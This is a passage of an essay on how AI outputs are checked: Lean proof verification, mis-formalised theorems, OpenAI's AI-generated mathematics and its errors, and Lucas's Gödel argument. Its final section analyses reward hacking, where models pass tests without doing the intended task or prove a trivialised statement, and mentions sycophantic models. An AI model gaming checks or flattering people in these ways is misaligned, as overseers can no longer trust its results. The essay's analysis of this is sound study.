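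A second experiment would compare two equally accurate checkers, one related to the model and one trained separately. Suppose the model gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong, and each checker misjudges 10 of the 100. If the separate checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, we'd expect it to catch nine of the ten wrong answers and reject nine of the right ones. If the related checker misses exactly the errors the model makes, it accepts all ten wrong answers.

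A critic might say that additions help because they supply more relevant information, so there is no need to talk about routes. Reynolds admits that this explanation predicts the same result as his own in the medical experiment. But if "information" means only what each checker receives before it gives a verdict, the critic should expect the two checkers to be equally useful. If it means anything that turns out to help, the critic can explain any result afterwards but can't predict results in advance. Reynolds accepts that his account fails if a simpler measure of information, fixed in advance, predicts new combinations of tools and tasks equally well. This is a fair test, but his simulations can't show that his account passes it, because he chose the rules that generated their data.

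Reliabilists could also reach Reynolds's verdicts by describing the process in enough detail, for example as answering medical questions from these particular records. Reynolds agrees, but says they need a principled way to choose the description before seeing the results. The barn facades case raised the same difficulty, and his list of routes may help with it. He grants that the choice also depends on what we want to predict, but once we state that, the results can still prove us wrong.

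The philosopher Quentin Ruyant treats a chatbot's sentences as props in a game of make-believe. Reynolds replies that a sentence can be right in the game and false about the world. He adds that once people use the sentence in a news report or a program, reviewers and readers can correct it.

### A proof in Lean

Reynolds mentions mathematics as a contrast, because a formal checker can correct a proof without observing anything. Lean is a proof assistant, a system for writing statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

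Take the theorem that no fraction gives 2 when squared. The usual proof is short:

1. Suppose (a/b)² = 2, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even. That makes a even too, so a = 2c for some whole number c.
3. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even as well.
4. So a and b are both divisible by 2, which contradicts step 1.

Most readers accept that if a² is even, then a is even too, but Lean requires a proof. The model can cite a theorem in Lean's library, or show that an odd number always has an odd square, since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. One part of Lean expands what the model wrote into a fully detailed proof. A small, fixed program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. If a step fails, Lean reports where the problem is and the model can try again.

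The kernel shares no training with the model, so it doesn't share the model's blind spots. A project listed on Reservoir relies on this by having the kernel recheck every contribution, so that even a hostile contributor can't get a bad proof into its library. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) described a language model that wrote Lean proofs for high-school competition problems. By August 2026 the company was publishing Lean proofs of ten results on research problems that had been open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

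A rejection doesn't show that a claim is false. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes a screenshot of an unfinished Lean proof of the theorem above. Lean has underlined in red the line meant to show that a and b have no common factor. This is true, because Lean stores fractions in their lowest terms, but the line as written doesn't prove it.

An acceptance shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the kernel and the computer work properly. Computers can fail, as the Pentium showed, but other people can rerun the check on a different machine with a different kernel. The author must also have left no gaps and added no axioms. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets people postpone proving a step, and anyone who adds 0 = 1 as an axiom can prove any statement.

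The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in the same Proofs and Prompts essay that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He is right that trusting Lean's kernel differs from seeing why a theorem holds. But the kernel's output depends on the proof in a way that an expert's reputation doesn't, so believing it is more like relying on a tested thermometer than taking someone's word.

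### When the formal statement is the wrong one

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which was proposed in 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might carelessly formalise it like this:

> For every even n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n.

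This is trivial to prove. Choosing 4 for both p and q makes the "if" part false, since 4 isn't prime, so the whole conditional is true for every n. The kernel would accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't settle Goldbach's conjecture.

A formal proof can also fail to match the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model needed roughly 88 hours to work out the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper.

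This is less damaging than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the formal statement is right, any valid proof of it establishes the theorem. But if the two proofs differ, the Lean check does not support the one mathematicians are reading.

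Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any ordinary computational problem, including Turing's problem of whether a program will ever finish. That rules out a method that works for every text, but a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its translation.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a formal version. OpenAI warned that some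 of the results without one could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Zvi (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. We would expect this, because Lean's kernel rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign.

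Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, people corrected a mistake the model had left in. In Reynolds's terms, the model and its reviewers together had some corrective control over those manuscripts, even without Lean.

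Reviewers' ability to check the rest depends on how many of the manuscripts they can read. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Zvi argues that the proofs must be fairly good, because plenty of mathematicians want to find a mistake and would have found more by now. That is some evidence, but he wrote soon after the release, when few people could have worked through the harder papers.

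By late November, mathematicians had still not settled whether the model's proofs were correct. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays a Financial Times interview with the number theorist Dongryul Kim about the model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Kim says the proof has simplified his own work, but nobody has verified it yet, and he doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

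Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model really solves 350 of 4,000 problems and that 2% of its failures look convincing enough to publish. Then 73 of the 423 published results are false, or about 17%. If it really solves only 50, 79 of 129 are false, or about 61%. A reader who sees only the published proofs can't tell these cases apart. If a result has a Lean proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter how many times the model failed first.

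### Lucas on what machines can't prove

Lean can't show that its own axioms are true. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic (one that never proves both a statement and its negation) can't prove its own consistency. He also showed that every such system leaves some truths unproved. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), concluded from the second result that minds aren't machines:

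1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a limited number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions. We can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, S.
2. Gödel's method gives us a sentence, G, that amounts to "G can't be proved in S".
3. If S is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
4. So G is true, and we can see that it is, but the machine can't produce it as a truth.
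5. The same applies to every consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Step 3 holds because S includes enough arithmetic to confirm any particular proof. If S proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G.

We could give the machine G as an extra axiom, but Lucas replies that this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever follows some rule for adding them, so the larger system has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had objected that people also make mistakes, and that someone who outdoes a machine in this way has outdone only that one machine. Lucas answers that he isn't asking which is superior. He argues that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must specify which machine, and that he can then name something it can't do.

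The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that S is consistent. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply to a similar argument in 1960. The reply is especially strong when S is meant to describe everything a person can prove, because the rules of S might be far too long and complicated for her to survey.

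Experts can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years basing arithmetic on logical axioms that he took to be sound, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. Lucas recognises that we may doubt whether people are consistent, but he answers that our contradictions are slips, like a machine's malfunctions, because we give them up when we notice them. Frege also gave up his axiom when he learned of the contradiction. People can be ready to give up any contradiction they notice and still have one that they haven't noticed.

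Even consistency doesn't guarantee truth. Lucas says early on that a consistent system can prove only truths, but he later describes an untrustworthy one, made by adding the negation of the Gödel sentence G to an ordinary set of axioms. That system is consistent but proves a falsehood. A kernel using those axioms would accept false theorems even if it applied every rule correctly.

A language model could print the Gödel sentence for Lean's system, along with Lucas's argument for it. The kernel would accept a proof only if someone added an assumption such as the system's consistency. Mathematicians who believe the sentence also rely on that assumption, which they base on long experience and an informal understanding of what the axioms describe. Even if Lucas were right that machines miss some truths, they could still be sensitive to others, just as the four-digit adding machine is sensitive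 to sums up to 9999.

### Passing the test instead

Most checkers are much weaker than Lean's kernel. Programmers usually check a program by running it on a few cases, and these tests can pass an incorrect program or fail a correct one.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, in which a model changes the code and tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require names in alphabetical order when the task didn't require it. Because OpenAI chose problems with many failures, the share for the whole set could be much lower, about 16% if the other 362 problems were all sound.

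Tests can also accept wrong programs. A program that computes Kripke's quus passes any test of addition that uses only numbers below 57. So does a program that stores the answers to the tested sums, as the music box with a hundred cylinders does. Training that rewards a model for passing such tests rewards these programs as much as one that really adds, and the model may learn to write whichever is easiest to find.

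Systems trained to pass a test can learn to satisfy the test instead of doing what it was meant to measure. Their output is still sensitive to whether the test will accept it. Reynolds says that models that tell people what they want to hear likewise track the wrong target accurately. Keeping some tests hidden can expose the problem, but if developers keep choosing between models by their scores on the hidden tests, they gradually select for satisfying those tests too.

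Lean doesn't remove this risk if the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI could easily change the meaning of a text while translating it, so that Lean accepts the result. A model rewarded only for accepted proofs would be rewarded for proving the trivial version of Goldbach's conjecture. If a mathematician writes the formal statement first and the model can't alter it, the model may fail to find a proof, but it can't substitute an easier theorem.
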